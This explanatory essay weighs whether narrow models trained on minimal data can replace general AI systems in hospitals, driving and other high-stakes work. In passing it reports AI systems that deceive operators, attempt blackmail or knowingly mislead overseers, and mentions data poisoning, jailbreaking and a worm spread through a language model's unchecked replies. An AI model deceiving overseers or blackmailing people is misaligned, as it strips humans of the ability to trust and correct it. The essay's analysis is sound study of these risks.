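# Can narrow models trained on minimal data replace general AI systems in high-stakes use?

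## What narrow models, minimal data and high-stakes use mean

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems in hospitals do one job, such as estimating from a breast X-ray how likely the patient is to have cancer. Others accept almost any question a doctor types in. Some researchers propose that hospitals, infrastructure operators and other users with little room for error should replace these general systems with narrow ones, and that developers should train the narrow systems only on the data the job needs. The proposal is hard to judge, partly because "narrow" can describe a model's abilities or its training data, and "minimal data" can mean few examples or few subjects.

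Transpara, a neural network made by ScreenPoint Medical, does only one task, which is to give a screening mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large number of internal values called parameters. According to Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software marks suspicious regions and scores each from 1 to 100, and any region scoring 60 or more gives the whole examination a score of 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* treats scores of 1 to 7 as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as high.

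ChatGPT for Healthcare does many jobs. OpenAI launched it in January 2026 and named Boston Children's Hospital, Cedars-Sinai and Memorial Sloan Kettering among the early adopters (OpenAI, 2026). A neurologist can ask it what might explain a patient's mental decline after a stroke and get a table of possible diagnoses with sources. It also drafts discharge summaries, helps with requests for insurers' approval and rewrites patient leaflets in plainer language.

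In a bounded task, such as scoring a mammogram, a developer can fix the inputs, outputs and measure of success in advance. The input is an image, the output is a number, and a biopsy or a later check-up shows whether the number was right. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that evaluators can then hold back some of the data, compare the model's predictions with the known outcomes, and have another team repeat the test. Evaluators also know what sort of input the model will receive in use, so the test can cover it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, attributes much of the safety of narrow tools to the conditions under which people build them: "bounded tasks, defined data, measurable outputs".

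Answering any clinical question is an open-ended task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes open-ended domains as having so many possible situations that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use.

Whether a model counts as narrow or general depends partly on how its use is described. *A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) gives the example of a language model that translates posts on a social network. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text), and the model looks more or less general depending on the description. The paper adds that some ordinary work, including translation and email drafting, is extremely hard to specify at all. Still, a hospital can often extract a bounded task from an open-ended one. For example, "flag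 known interactions between the drugs on this list" is much less open-ended than "answer the pharmacist's questions". A large part of the dispute is over how much high-stakes work can be divided this way.

### Narrow, specialised and general models

A narrow model can do one task or a small family of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. A general model, such as the one behind a leading chatbot, learns from broad data and can attempt almost any task a user gives it. Some models are harder to classify. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of biological molecules, and the same report counts it as general-purpose because scientists can adapt models of that type to related problems, such as finding where a small molecule will bind. But it cannot write a discharge summary, and most people would call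 it narrow.

General models get their breadth from pretraining. Developers train a network on an enormous and varied body of data to predict missing pieces, usually words. The missing pieces are themselves the correct answers, so nobody has to label the data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result, called a base model, can do many things it was not specifically trained for.

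Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose, such as radiological images. It does not reduce the size of the network or the amount of data that went into the base model.

A specialised model is a model adapted to a domain, and it need not be narrow. At launch, ChatGPT for Healthcare ran on OpenAI's general GPT-5.2 models. According to OpenAI, more than 260 physicians had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs, and their feedback was used in training. Such feedback can change how a model answers medical questions, but it is not meant to remove the model's capabilities in chemistry or coding.

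Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that today's domain-specific models are typically fine-tuned general models. The general model's other capabilities tend to survive fine-tuning, because a capability is "extremely hard" to remove once a base model has it (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, 2026). Wang and colleagues accordingly classify a general model fine-tuned for a single prediction task as still general. So one can infer very little from the label "medical AI" about what else a product can do.

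A model's size doesn't determine whether it is narrow, either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the European Union's AI law presumes that a model is general-purpose if it generates language, images from text or video from text and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly what a model with a billion parameters needs. But a model trained with less computation still counts if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and the law firm Freshfields notes that a model above the threshold does not count if it only transcribes speech or sharpens images. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer to count the tasks that outside users can request, and on that measure a recommendation system with trillions of parameters is specialised. A hospital that replaces a large chatbot with a small one on its own computers may save money and keep patient data on site, but it is still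 using a general model, and a less capable one.

### Fewer examples or fewer subjects

Minimal data is training data limited to what the task needs. A developer can limit it by using fewer examples of each subject, or by dropping whole subjects and keeping as many examples of the rest as possible. Transpara's training data is minimal only in the second sense. ScreenPoint trained version 1.7 on a single subject, mammograms, but used more than 200,000 of them, including over 10,000 that showed biopsy-confirmed cancers. It used even more data for a later version.

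Removing training examples that look redundant or unhelpful, while trying to keep accuracy, is usually called data pruning. The remaining examples form a coreset, a small subset on which a model trains nearly as well as on the full dataset. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) defines the problem formally. Given a full dataset T and a pruning ratio α between 0 and 1, the task is to find, among all subsets S with |S|/|T| ≤ 1 − α, the one whose trained model has the lowest expected error on new cases from the same source as T. With α at 0.95, for example, at most 5% of the data remains. The definition assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and a hospital would need to check that assumption.

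In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) pruned a dataset of about 83,000 retinal scans in four classes. A model trained on all the scans was close to perfect. With 5% of them, several simple selection methods, including random choice, came within one percentage point of that result. A method that kept the scans that were hardest for an early version of the model fell to 27.65%. Unlike the successful subsets, the one it selected did not represent typical scans.

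Moser and colleagues call this property coverage and measure it as the share of the data distribution within a set distance of some retained example. Common cases therefore dominate the measure, and a coreset could cover 99% of the distribution yet contain nothing resembling a rare disease.

Every model in the retinal comparison learned the same four classes, so the result concerns redundancy among similar images. It cannot show whether a language model for hospital pharmacists could do without the history, fiction and computer code in its training text. The distinction also matters for safety, because pruning that works as intended reduces the computation needed for training but leaves the model with about the same abilities, including dangerous ones. If narrower data makes a model safer, it must be because whole subjects were left out.

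### Allowlists and denylists

Data filtering means removing a subject from the training data so that the model does not learn it. A developer can use an allowlist, which includes only the data the task needs, or a denylist, which includes everything except data that someone has marked as dangerous. Both terms come from computer security.

Training only on data from a short allowlist produces a narrow model, while removing data on a denylist produces a general model with a gap in its knowledge. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers used a denylist, removing documents flagged for knowledge related to biological threats and training language models on the rest. Developers have long used both methods for more ordinary purposes. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compares filters that remove toxic text with filters that keep text resembling known good sources, and *A Survey on Data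 Selection for Language Models* (2024) covers selecting data for a particular domain and removing toxic content in separate chapters.

To write a denylist, the developer has to know every danger in advance, and any that are missed remain in the model. An allowlist instead requires knowing everything the task will need, and omissions reduce performance. That is reasonable to expect for a bounded task but close to impossible for an open-ended one, which is why allowlists and narrow models go together. El-Mhamdi and colleagues appeal to the security principle of least privilege, under which each component of a system gets only the access its job requires. An allowlist applies the same principle to knowledge. However, an allowlist offers no protection when the task itself requires hazardous knowledge, as with a model for tracing disease outbreaks, which has to learn about pathogens.

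Researchers who work on denylists use "forget domain" for the subjects a model should lack and "retain domain" for those it should keep. The two are usually hard to separate, and *DETER* (2026) notes that a filter removes useful retain-domain material whenever it flags a document by mistake. These researchers also measure tamper resistance, the amount of further training someone would need to restore the missing capability.

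### Making the network smaller

Two other techniques often come up under the heading of smaller or narrower AI, and neither is a way of cutting training data.

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". In the standard version, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible answer, which carry more information than the answer alone. The student is a smaller network, but it covers a narrower range of subjects only if the developer restricts the questions on which it copies the teacher. Distillation can also make a model seem to depend on less data than it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by leading systems. That count excludes the data used to train those leading systems and the base model the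 researchers started from.

The similarly named data distillation does shrink the data, and it belongs with coresets. *Data Distillation* (Sachdeva and McAuley, 2023) surveys methods that compress a dataset into a tiny set of synthetic examples that replace the real ones.

Model pruning removes parts of a network after training. Michaud and colleagues switch off one component at a time, such as a single neuron, and record how much the model's error on the wanted task changes. They then delete components, starting with those that changed the error least. This makes the network smaller, and the hope is that it also removes the unwanted skills. However, skills are often not neatly separated into different components, so pruning may not remove the unwanted ones.

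### High-stakes use and replacement

A use is high-stakes when an error could do serious harm and would be hard to undo. *Article 7* of the EU's AI Act lists what the European Commission must weigh before it adds a use to the law's high-risk category, including how intense the harm could be, how many people it could reach, whether those people can opt out, and whether someone can easily correct or reverse the outcome. Under the article, harm to health or safety never counts as easily reversible.

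The stakes depend on how a model is used. If ChatGPT for Healthcare drafts a clumsy leaflet, a nurse can fix it, but if it leaves the right diagnosis off a list and the doctor does not notice, the patient may go months without the right treatment. A hospital could therefore sensibly replace it in one role and keep it in the other, so the question of replacement has to be considered separately for each role.

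A narrow model can replace a general one in a given role if it performs equally well on average, performs acceptably on rare cases, and introduces no new hazard. Average performance is measured across the mix of cases that arise in the workplace, which may differ from the mix in a published test.

Rare cases need a separate condition because an average can hide them. If a disease appears in one scan in a hundred, a model that always misses it loses only one percentage point of overall accuracy. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on the subgroup it handles worst. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, Transpara found more of the cancers than the average radiologist did, but it caught 8 of the 12 triple-negative tumours, an aggressive type, while the average radiologist caught 10. Twelve tumours are far too few to establish a real difference,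 and the comparison is with people, not with a general AI system. But a hospital would want to know whether the difference is real before it removed a person or a system from the process. The acceptable level of accuracy will depend on who else checks the images, and in that study two radiologists also read every one.

The last condition, no new hazard, requires that narrow models not introduce dangers that the general system did not have. A model that outputs only a score cannot indicate that an image shows something it never learned about. A hospital with thirty narrow tools has to update each one, and any tool's output can go wrong on its way into the next. These dangers should be compared with those of the system already in place, much as analysts of AI risk speak of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists.

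All this assumes that a narrow model exists to test. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* recommends narrow tools wherever they are viable, but acknowledges that they often will not be, because the training data does not exist, the task is too new or development costs too much.

### Misuse, misalignment and mistakes

Much of the argument for narrow models concerns two dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as a hacker who uses one to help attack a power company. Misalignment is when an AI system pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend.

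*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, limits "misalignment" to cases in which the system in some sense knows that it is acting against its developer's intent. Without this limit, a literal reading of the definition would cover every error a machine makes. A system is misaligned, for example, if it gives its overseers a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong. The paper uses "knows" very loosely, so a bias picked up in training can qualify. It calls harm that the system did not foresee a mistake. In its example, an AI agent running a power grid causes a blackout by overloading a transmission line that it does not know is due for maintenance.

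The remedies for misuse, misalignment and mistakes also differ. Removing a subject from the training data could plausibly hinder misuse, since a model cannot easily explain what it never learned. Its effect on misalignment is much less clear, because misalignment concerns how a system uses the abilities it has. Removal may also cause more mistakes, if the missing material would have helped the model recognise an unusual case. Most failures that a hospital sees from either kind of system will probably be mistakes, such as Transpara overlooking a tumour.

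## The case for replacing general systems with narrow ones

No single author makes the whole case for replacing general systems with narrow ones. Its parts come from computer security, software engineering and research on the risks of advanced AI, and its supporters disagree about some of them. In its strongest form, the argument is this:

1. Most high-stakes tasks are bounded, or people can divide them into tasks that are.
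2. A narrow model can do each of these tasks well enough.
3. A system that lacks an ability cannot use it or lend it to an attacker.
4. People can specify, test and verify a narrow system more easily than a general one.
5. So a general system adds risk to most high-stakes work without need.

### Most high-stakes tasks are bounded

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a set of services instead of the single agent with its own goals that people commonly picture. People value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or caring for a patient, and no one service needs every ability. A developer can limit a service's purpose, scope of action, resources and permitted side effects. For example, a system built to study cancer could be restricted to running experiments in particular laboratories.

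Drexler's model case is translation. Each job ends when the text is translated, so a system trained only on the quality and cost of each translation gains nothing from planning beyond it. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues list translation among the tasks that are extremely hard to specify. These views are compatible because Drexler does not think a bounded task needs a formal specification. The training examples, scoring rule and computing budget limit the task without anyone having to define a good translation. A hospital needs a stricter standard because it has to decide in advance what counts as an error.

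Drexler's claim that most high-stakes tasks are bounded is empirical, and he argues for it mainly from examples. Even if no service needs every ability, many could need a lot of them. Someone could test the claim by following staff in a hospital ward or a power-grid control room, listing the decisions that could seriously hurt people, and counting how many are bounded. The claim would fail if most were not bounded, or if dividing the work caused new errors in handovers between tasks. A simple count could mislead, because a few open-ended decisions may account for most of the harm.

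### A narrow model can do them well enough

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks narrow tools are often better than general ones. His 2025 essay *Chatbots are a waste of AI's real potential*, written for the New York Times and reprinted in the Straits Times, urged the industry to focus on tools built for particular problems. He cites Waymo, which makes self-driving cars, and Google DeepMind as positive examples in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, a post about the essay.

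Marcus argues against general systems by citing their errors and a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which 95% of companies that ran AI pilots saw little or no return. The poor returns are weak evidence because they don't show that a narrow tool would have done the same jobs better, and because general models have improved a great deal since his essay appeared in October 2025.

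Michaud and colleagues also favour narrow models, but they observe that the most capable systems in any domain are general. They treat building strong narrow systems as an open research problem. Their experiments on an artificial task suggest that some narrow skills are hard to learn without broader training, though they note that a self-driving car does not need to learn from vast amounts of text.

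There is also a statistical reason to expect broad training to help, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise against their own position. It is called Stein's paradox. Suppose someone has one noisy measurement of each of p unrelated quantities, x₁ to xₚ, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. But when p is at least 3, multiplying every measurement by

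1 − (p − 2) / (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₚ²)

gives a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true values are. With measurements of 1, 2 and 2, the factor is 1 − 1/9, so each estimate shrinks by about 11%. Learning from all the data together therefore beats learning from each part separately, even when the parts have nothing to do with one another.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the theorem leaves out the computation required and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from. When a model learns from everything, an attacker can distort its results in one area by planting false examples in another, which is called data poisoning. Recommendation systems learn each person's tastes partly from other people's, and fake accounts have used this to influence what billions of people see. Neither reply shows that a narrow model would be more accurate on clean data. For high-stakes use, a better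 reply may be that the theorem covers only the total error. The estimate of any single quantity can still get worse, and a hospital may care mostly about one disease.

The same paper warns that specialisation can go too far. It borrows the biological term hypertelia, which means the growth of an organ until it hinders the animal, as with antlers too heavy for the deer. Likewise, a tool fitted too closely to one setting may fail in another. For example, a mammogram model trained on images from one make of scanner might do badly on images from another make.

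Testing narrow and general models on the same cases could refute the claim that narrow models are good enough. The claim would fail if well-funded narrow models kept performing worse on average, or kept missing rare cases that general models caught. If the best narrow models turned out to be cut-down general ones, that would weaken only the proposal to train on minimal data. Hospitals could still use the narrow models, but someone would have to train the general models first.

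### A system cannot use or lend an ability it lacks

This claim is true almost by definition. The empirical questions are whether narrow systems lack the dangerous abilities and whether lacking them makes anyone safer.

One of Drexler's two reasons to expect a system to lack irrelevant abilities is that it lacks the information they require. A system's outputs can contain only information that was in its training and inputs or that it can infer from them, and inference has limits. For example, nobody could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. The same limit applies when several systems work together, because a component cannot pass on information it does not have, however it encodes its messages.

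The other reason is that unneeded abilities use up computation. Drexler argues that a translation system optimised for efficiency will therefore not be able to plan a route for a vehicle. A developer can strengthen this effect by penalising computation during training more heavily than its actual price justifies.

Only the argument from missing information supports training on minimal data, which Drexler does not ask for. He expects a translation system to benefit from deep knowledge of chemistry, engineering and history, and considers that knowledge harmless when the system uses it only to translate. But the network would still contain the chemistry, and someone who stole the network might be able to retrain it to answer questions about chemical weapons.

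The argument from cost has weakened. In a follow-up four years later, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services. Instead, a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. One likely reason is that a developer can spread the cost of training a broad model over many uses, so it makes financial sense to keep abilities that a given user doesn't need. Drexler also noted that, with the right prompt, such a model can play the part of an AI system proposing plans for world conquest.

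El-Mhamdi and colleagues reach a similar position from computer security. They cite Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 work for the principle of least privilege, under which each component of a larger system gets only the access it needs. An AI model in use should typically receive its input data and the necessary hardware, with no access to the internet, files, webcam or keyboard. If the model is flawed or has been hacked, the damage is limited to what it could reach.

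A hospital could apply least privilege to a general model too, by running it on an isolated computer. The principle favours narrow models only if knowledge counts as a privilege. A good reason to count it is that an administrator can cut off a model's internet access in seconds but cannot easily remove what it has learned. But that knowledge can do harm only through the model's outputs, which the hospital can restrict.

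Supporters of narrow AI differ on whether such restrictions are enough. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer to measure specialisation by the number of tasks open to outside users. By that measure, a general model that accepts only lists of drugs and returns only known interactions would be specialised. Michaud and colleagues want smaller networks that contain no irrelevant knowledge. Their approach would offer more protection if someone stole the model or got around the restrictions, but it is harder to achieve.

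Restricted systems can still cause harm. For example, El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe how an attacker could spread a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) through an email program that sends a language model's replies without checking them. Still, they expect general models to be easier to attack, because malicious examples are harder to spot in a highly varied dataset and models that accept longer inputs give attackers more room for jailbreaking (writing prompts that get around a model's safety restrictions). They also argue that models with more parameters are harder to protect against poisoning and privacy leaks, but that is an argument against all large models, including specialised ones.

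Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may have fewer of the capabilities that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Marcus is more concerned with misalignment. In a New York Times essay that Goforth quotes in *Stop Deploying General-Purpose AI Models For Everything*, Marcus refers to studies in which generative AI deceived its operators or attempted blackmail. He writes that Waymo's driving systems and AlphaFold "won't misbehave that way" because they operate within much narrower limits. This is plausible for blackmail, since AlphaFold cannot write threats, but narrow systems can still make mistakes, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

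This part of the case would be weaker if a model could work out a dangerous subject that its developer had left out of the training data, or if an attacker could restore the missing ability with a little further training. Removing bomb-making from a hospital chatbot's training data would also achieve little if an attacker could use a general model instead, which is probably the case.

### Narrow systems are easier to specify and test

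Software engineers routinely divide complex systems into modules with clearly defined jobs, so they can build and test each one separately. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short digital fingerprint. Because it does only this, researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades, and virtually all complex modern software relies on it.

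Drexler expects similar benefits from AI services. Developers could test a component on its own and reuse it in other systems once they trusted it. Test results would also be easier to interpret than those from a system with its own goals, which might have a reason to deceive its testers. When a system combines many services, people could also monitor which ones it uses. If a system that organises food production started using a service for making neurotoxins, that would be a clear warning.

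SHA-256 is a favorable example, though, because people wrote it to an exact specification. A neural network learns from examples, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that learning systems are poorly suited to this kind of specification. They add that a full specification of some tasks might run to more than a million lines of code, and that people disagree about what other tasks, such as content moderation, should achieve. For these cases they propose specifying who decides and how, much as societies set rules for making and changing the law because they cannot write down the right sentence for every crime. One project they cite, WeBuildAI, gave donors, recipients and volunteers a say in how an algorithm distributed donated food. Such rules may make a decision fairer, but a tester still has no correct answer to compare it with.

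Narrow networks have fewer kinds of input to test, and Michaud and colleagues suggest that they may also be easier to understand from the inside and that their properties may be easier to verify. One could test the claimed advantage by comparing narrow and general systems in the same role. The role has to be the same because a hospital that uses a general model only to score mammograms can test it on mammograms too. The claim would be wrong if tests before deployment predicted later failures no better for the narrow systems.

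### Particular uses or an alternative to AGI

Besides the four premises, the case for replacement requires that the narrow systems not bring equally serious risks of their own. Drexler does not claim that AI services are inherently safe. They could help people with bad intentions or make harmful applications more addictive, and he sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the law should at least not favour general models. They object that the EU's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than general ones, and compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on an eye.

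Supporters of narrow AI also disagree about how far replacement should go. Some focus mainly on particular uses, while others want narrow tools instead of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle almost any problem as flexibly and resourcefully as a human expert. El-Mhamdi and colleagues limit their case to systems that outsiders use, and accept that a country might want its own general system for autonomy. Marcus believes AGI could change the world, but considers it the wrong goal "at least for now".

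Drexler wants to keep general abilities but provide them through many coordinated services. He thinks people will probably build AGI agents anyway unless someone prevents it. In his follow-up, he still considered powerful single agents riskier than equally capable systems made up of task-focused ones.

Michaud, the physicist Max Tegmark and their colleagues argue that an ecosystem of narrow "tool AI" may reduce the risk of people losing control of AI, because a system needs a wide range of skills to operate on its own in the world. *A song for a better future with AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents narrow tools as a middle way between stopping AI development and racing to build AGI. Its author thinks tools like AlphaFold could help people achieve almost everything that AGI could, and welcomes similar arguments in Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*.

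The broader position, that the world should give up AGI, requires much more evidence. A hospital can decide one role at a time, but a world without AGI would lose whatever narrow tools could not provide, and developers everywhere would have to hold back. A successful mammogram model is therefore good evidence for using narrow AI to read mammograms, but very weak evidence that the world could do without AGI. The two positions also imply different standards for performance. Someone who fears that AGI could cause a global catastrophe might accept a narrow model that misses slightly more cancers, but a hospital would find that much harder to justify to its patients.

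## The case for keeping general systems, whole or trimmed

Some people who favor general systems for high-stakes work would keep them whole, because broad knowledge helps with cases nobody planned for. Others would keep most of the breadth and remove or lock only the capabilities that could help someone do great harm, such as advanced virology. Both groups doubt that a hospital gains much by removing knowledge that is merely irrelevant.

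### The bitter lesson

The historical argument for general systems usually starts with *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the AI researcher Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton argued that over 70 years of research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have beaten methods built on human expertise. Many chess researchers tried to program in an understanding of the game, but a program that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go two decades later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Each time, building in expert knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off and a method based on search or learning overtook that approach.

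These examples support general systems less than people sometimes assume. Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, could only play chess, so Sutton's general methods produced a narrow system. Michael Nielsen, in rough notes on Sutton's essay, also points out that Deep Blue combined search with expert chess knowledge.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept Sutton's lesson but still favour specialists. They distinguish domain knowledge from domain specialisation. They argue that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. One reason is negative transfer, in which learning one task makes a network worse at another because both use the same limited capacity. They also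 cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every problem. The theorem is weak evidence here because it averages over all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern. A hospital's tasks have a lot in common, and Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues acknowledge that training on related tasks can help.

A defender of general systems could draw a stronger argument from Sutton's history, though Sutton doesn't make it. An allowlist builds in human expertise, because someone has to judge what the task needs, and such judgements may help a system at first but later hold it back. Goldfeder and colleagues don't really answer this argument, because they want systems to learn generic knowledge from unlabelled data before specialising. They make a good case for specialised models but not for minimal data.

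### Cases that nobody specified

Some Tesla cars have disengaged their autopilot because a truck ahead was carrying traffic lights. Others have braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such unusual combinations of familiar objects semantic anomalies. The car behind the truck recognised the traffic lights correctly but lacked the knowledge that trucks sometimes carry them. A developer writing an allowlist for driving would probably not have thought to include that fact.

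The researchers recreated 50 such anomalies in a driving simulator. Twice a second, an object detector described the scene in words and an early OpenAI language model assessed whether anything might cause the car to make a mistake. This monitor caught 92% of the anomalies, while two standard detectors of unusual inputs caught 30% and 48%. The scoring was generous, since a single alarm while the object was in view counted as a catch, and the monitor also raised false alarms on 22% of normal observations. The detector that caught 48% had almost as many false alarms, however, so more frequent alarms don't explain the difference. But the language model caught only 9% of the cases in which the car's vision system misidentified an object, while one of the standard detectors caught 80% at a similar rate of false alarms.

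More recent tests also suggest that broad knowledge helps most in unusual situations. *SteerVLA* (2026) describes a driving system guided by a general model's reasoning. The system beat the best earlier systems by 4.77 points on a full set of simulated scenarios and by 8.04 points on 11 rare ones.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested models on real recordings of accidents, road closures, bad weather and other uncommon scenes. Three general-purpose models without driving-specific training scored between 3.57 and 4.18 for their planned routes, while three driving systems that don't reason in words scored between 2.74 and 3.52. Alpamayo 2, a driving model that does reason in words, scored highest at 5.06. Most models' average scores still corresponded to ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.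 The models also often acted against their own reasoning. Alpamayo 2 fully followed its reasoning in only 14% of scenes. When reasoning and action disagreed, the reasoning was usually better, so a system can understand an unusual scene and still drive badly.

Waymo's cars, which Marcus praises as narrow AI, are weak evidence for training on minimal data because Waymo uses general models to develop them. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a component trained using Gemini, Google's general model, whose world knowledge helps the car interpret rare scenes. The company's simulator builds on Genie 3, a general model that generates interactive environments. Waymo (2026) reports that the simulator can produce unusual events such as a tornado or an encounter with an elephant.

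But Waymo doesn't let the general model drive alone. In a later post, Waymo (2026) says that models combining vision and language are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness, so a faster component handles immediate reactions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai warns that even the best models still hallucinate, or make things up, and that a car can't start again after an error. These are a company's descriptions of its own product and don't measure how much the general knowledge improves safety, but they show that a system can offer a single service while drawing on very broad training.

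Supporters of narrow models can reply that a narrow system doesn't have to understand an odd case if it can recognise one and hand it to a person. This argument is good for mammograms, which can wait for a radiologist, but much weaker for a car on a motorway. As the traffic lights show, recognising an odd case can itself take broad knowledge. A compromise would be to use a general model that can flag odd cases but not act on them.

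### Instructions and combined tasks

Broad knowledge also helps a system work out what people want. A nurse who asks for help getting a patient ready to go home may mean the prescriptions, the transport, the stairs at the patient's house or all of them. Before the job can be divided among narrow tools, someone or something has to understand the whole request.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) questioned whether the separate services Drexler proposed could replace a general system. To write the comments, Ngo had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, essays and background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service for understanding an idea and another for writing essays would share that work. Combining many services to handle new tasks would also take a broad understanding of the world, so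 the coordinator might itself be a general system. Ngo thought powerful services were hard to make safe individually, and weak ones were hard to combine into something that could compete with a unified system.

Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute contains a partial answer: AI services can include developing new services, so people who met an unforeseen task could have a tool built for it. This might work for a new disease that spreads over months, but not for an emergency already under way. Ngo agreed with Drexler about the nearer future, expecting AI services to replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI.

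### What users will choose

Even if narrow systems were safer, people might not choose them. The best-known argument of this kind is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. It compares tool AIs, which give people information to act on, as Google Maps does, with agent AIs, which act by themselves.

Gwern expects agents to outcompete systems that only give advice, for two reasons. First, users want results more than advice, and waiting for a person slows a system down. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed. Second, agents should become more intelligent because they can choose what to examine and which experiments to try. AlphaGo, a Go program, first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions absent from the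 human games. Gwern adds that a model trained only on experts' routine work may fail badly outside it, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and so the data contain few examples of them.

But a narrow system can be an agent, as AlphaGo was, and a general system can be a tool, such as a chatbot that only answers a doctor's questions. So most of Gwern's evidence supports letting systems act, not giving them broad knowledge. The point about competition applies better to general systems, because buyers may well prefer one system that can do more. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise attributes companies' efforts to build agents partly to user demand.

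This prediction is least secure for high-stakes work. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the adoption of agents, and both are strong in hospitals and power companies. A system's popularity also doesn't show that it is safe. The argument is more damaging to the proposal that the whole world should give up AGI than to the use of narrow models in high-stakes work.

Cost may also push buyers toward general systems. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a hypothetical example in which automating each task separately costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion to adapt it to each task. Ten tasks would then cost $10 trillion with separate models and about $1.01 trillion with a general one. The example assumes that every narrow model costs as much as a general one, but a model that reads mammograms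 costs far less. According to the post, specialised models would probably also be cheaper to run, and a flaw in a shared general model could spread to everything built on it.

### Keeping a general core and locking the dangerous parts

The case for trimming rests on the dual-use dilemma described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026). The knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, and the skills that protect a computer network also help people attack one. Developers help attackers if they offer these capabilities to everyone, but lose the benefits if they withhold them from everyone. The paper proposes giving each user only the capabilities they legitimately need. A vaccine laboratory might get virology without cybersecurity, and a hospital's billing office would get neither.

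Developers already screen models' outputs and train models to refuse dangerous requests. These measures leave the capability in place, and attackers can often get around them. Developers can also try to make a trained model unlearn a subject, but a little fine-tuning may restore the knowledge. Researchers therefore turned to filtering training data. Roland and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. *Deep Ignorance* concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. In the other example, Anthropic researchers filtered out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

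Filtering produces one fixed model, so five groups of users with different needs would require five expensive training runs. Modular pretraining is meant to avoid this. The network has a large core and a small module for each sensitive subject. When the training text is about virology, training always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time. Much of the specialist knowledge therefore collects in the module, which the developer can switch off for users who don't need it. Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 versions of the model from a single training run. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching modules off removed capabilities about as well as filtering did.

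Supporters of trimming can accept that a system cannot misuse an ability it lacks without agreeing that everything a task doesn't need should be removed. Michaud and colleagues observe that the best coding models also know about Roman history and home cooking. That knowledge wouldn't help someone make a weapon, and general knowledge may occasionally help with an unusual case. If the serious dangers are concentrated in a few subjects, removing only those could provide much of the safety benefit while losing far less useful knowledge.

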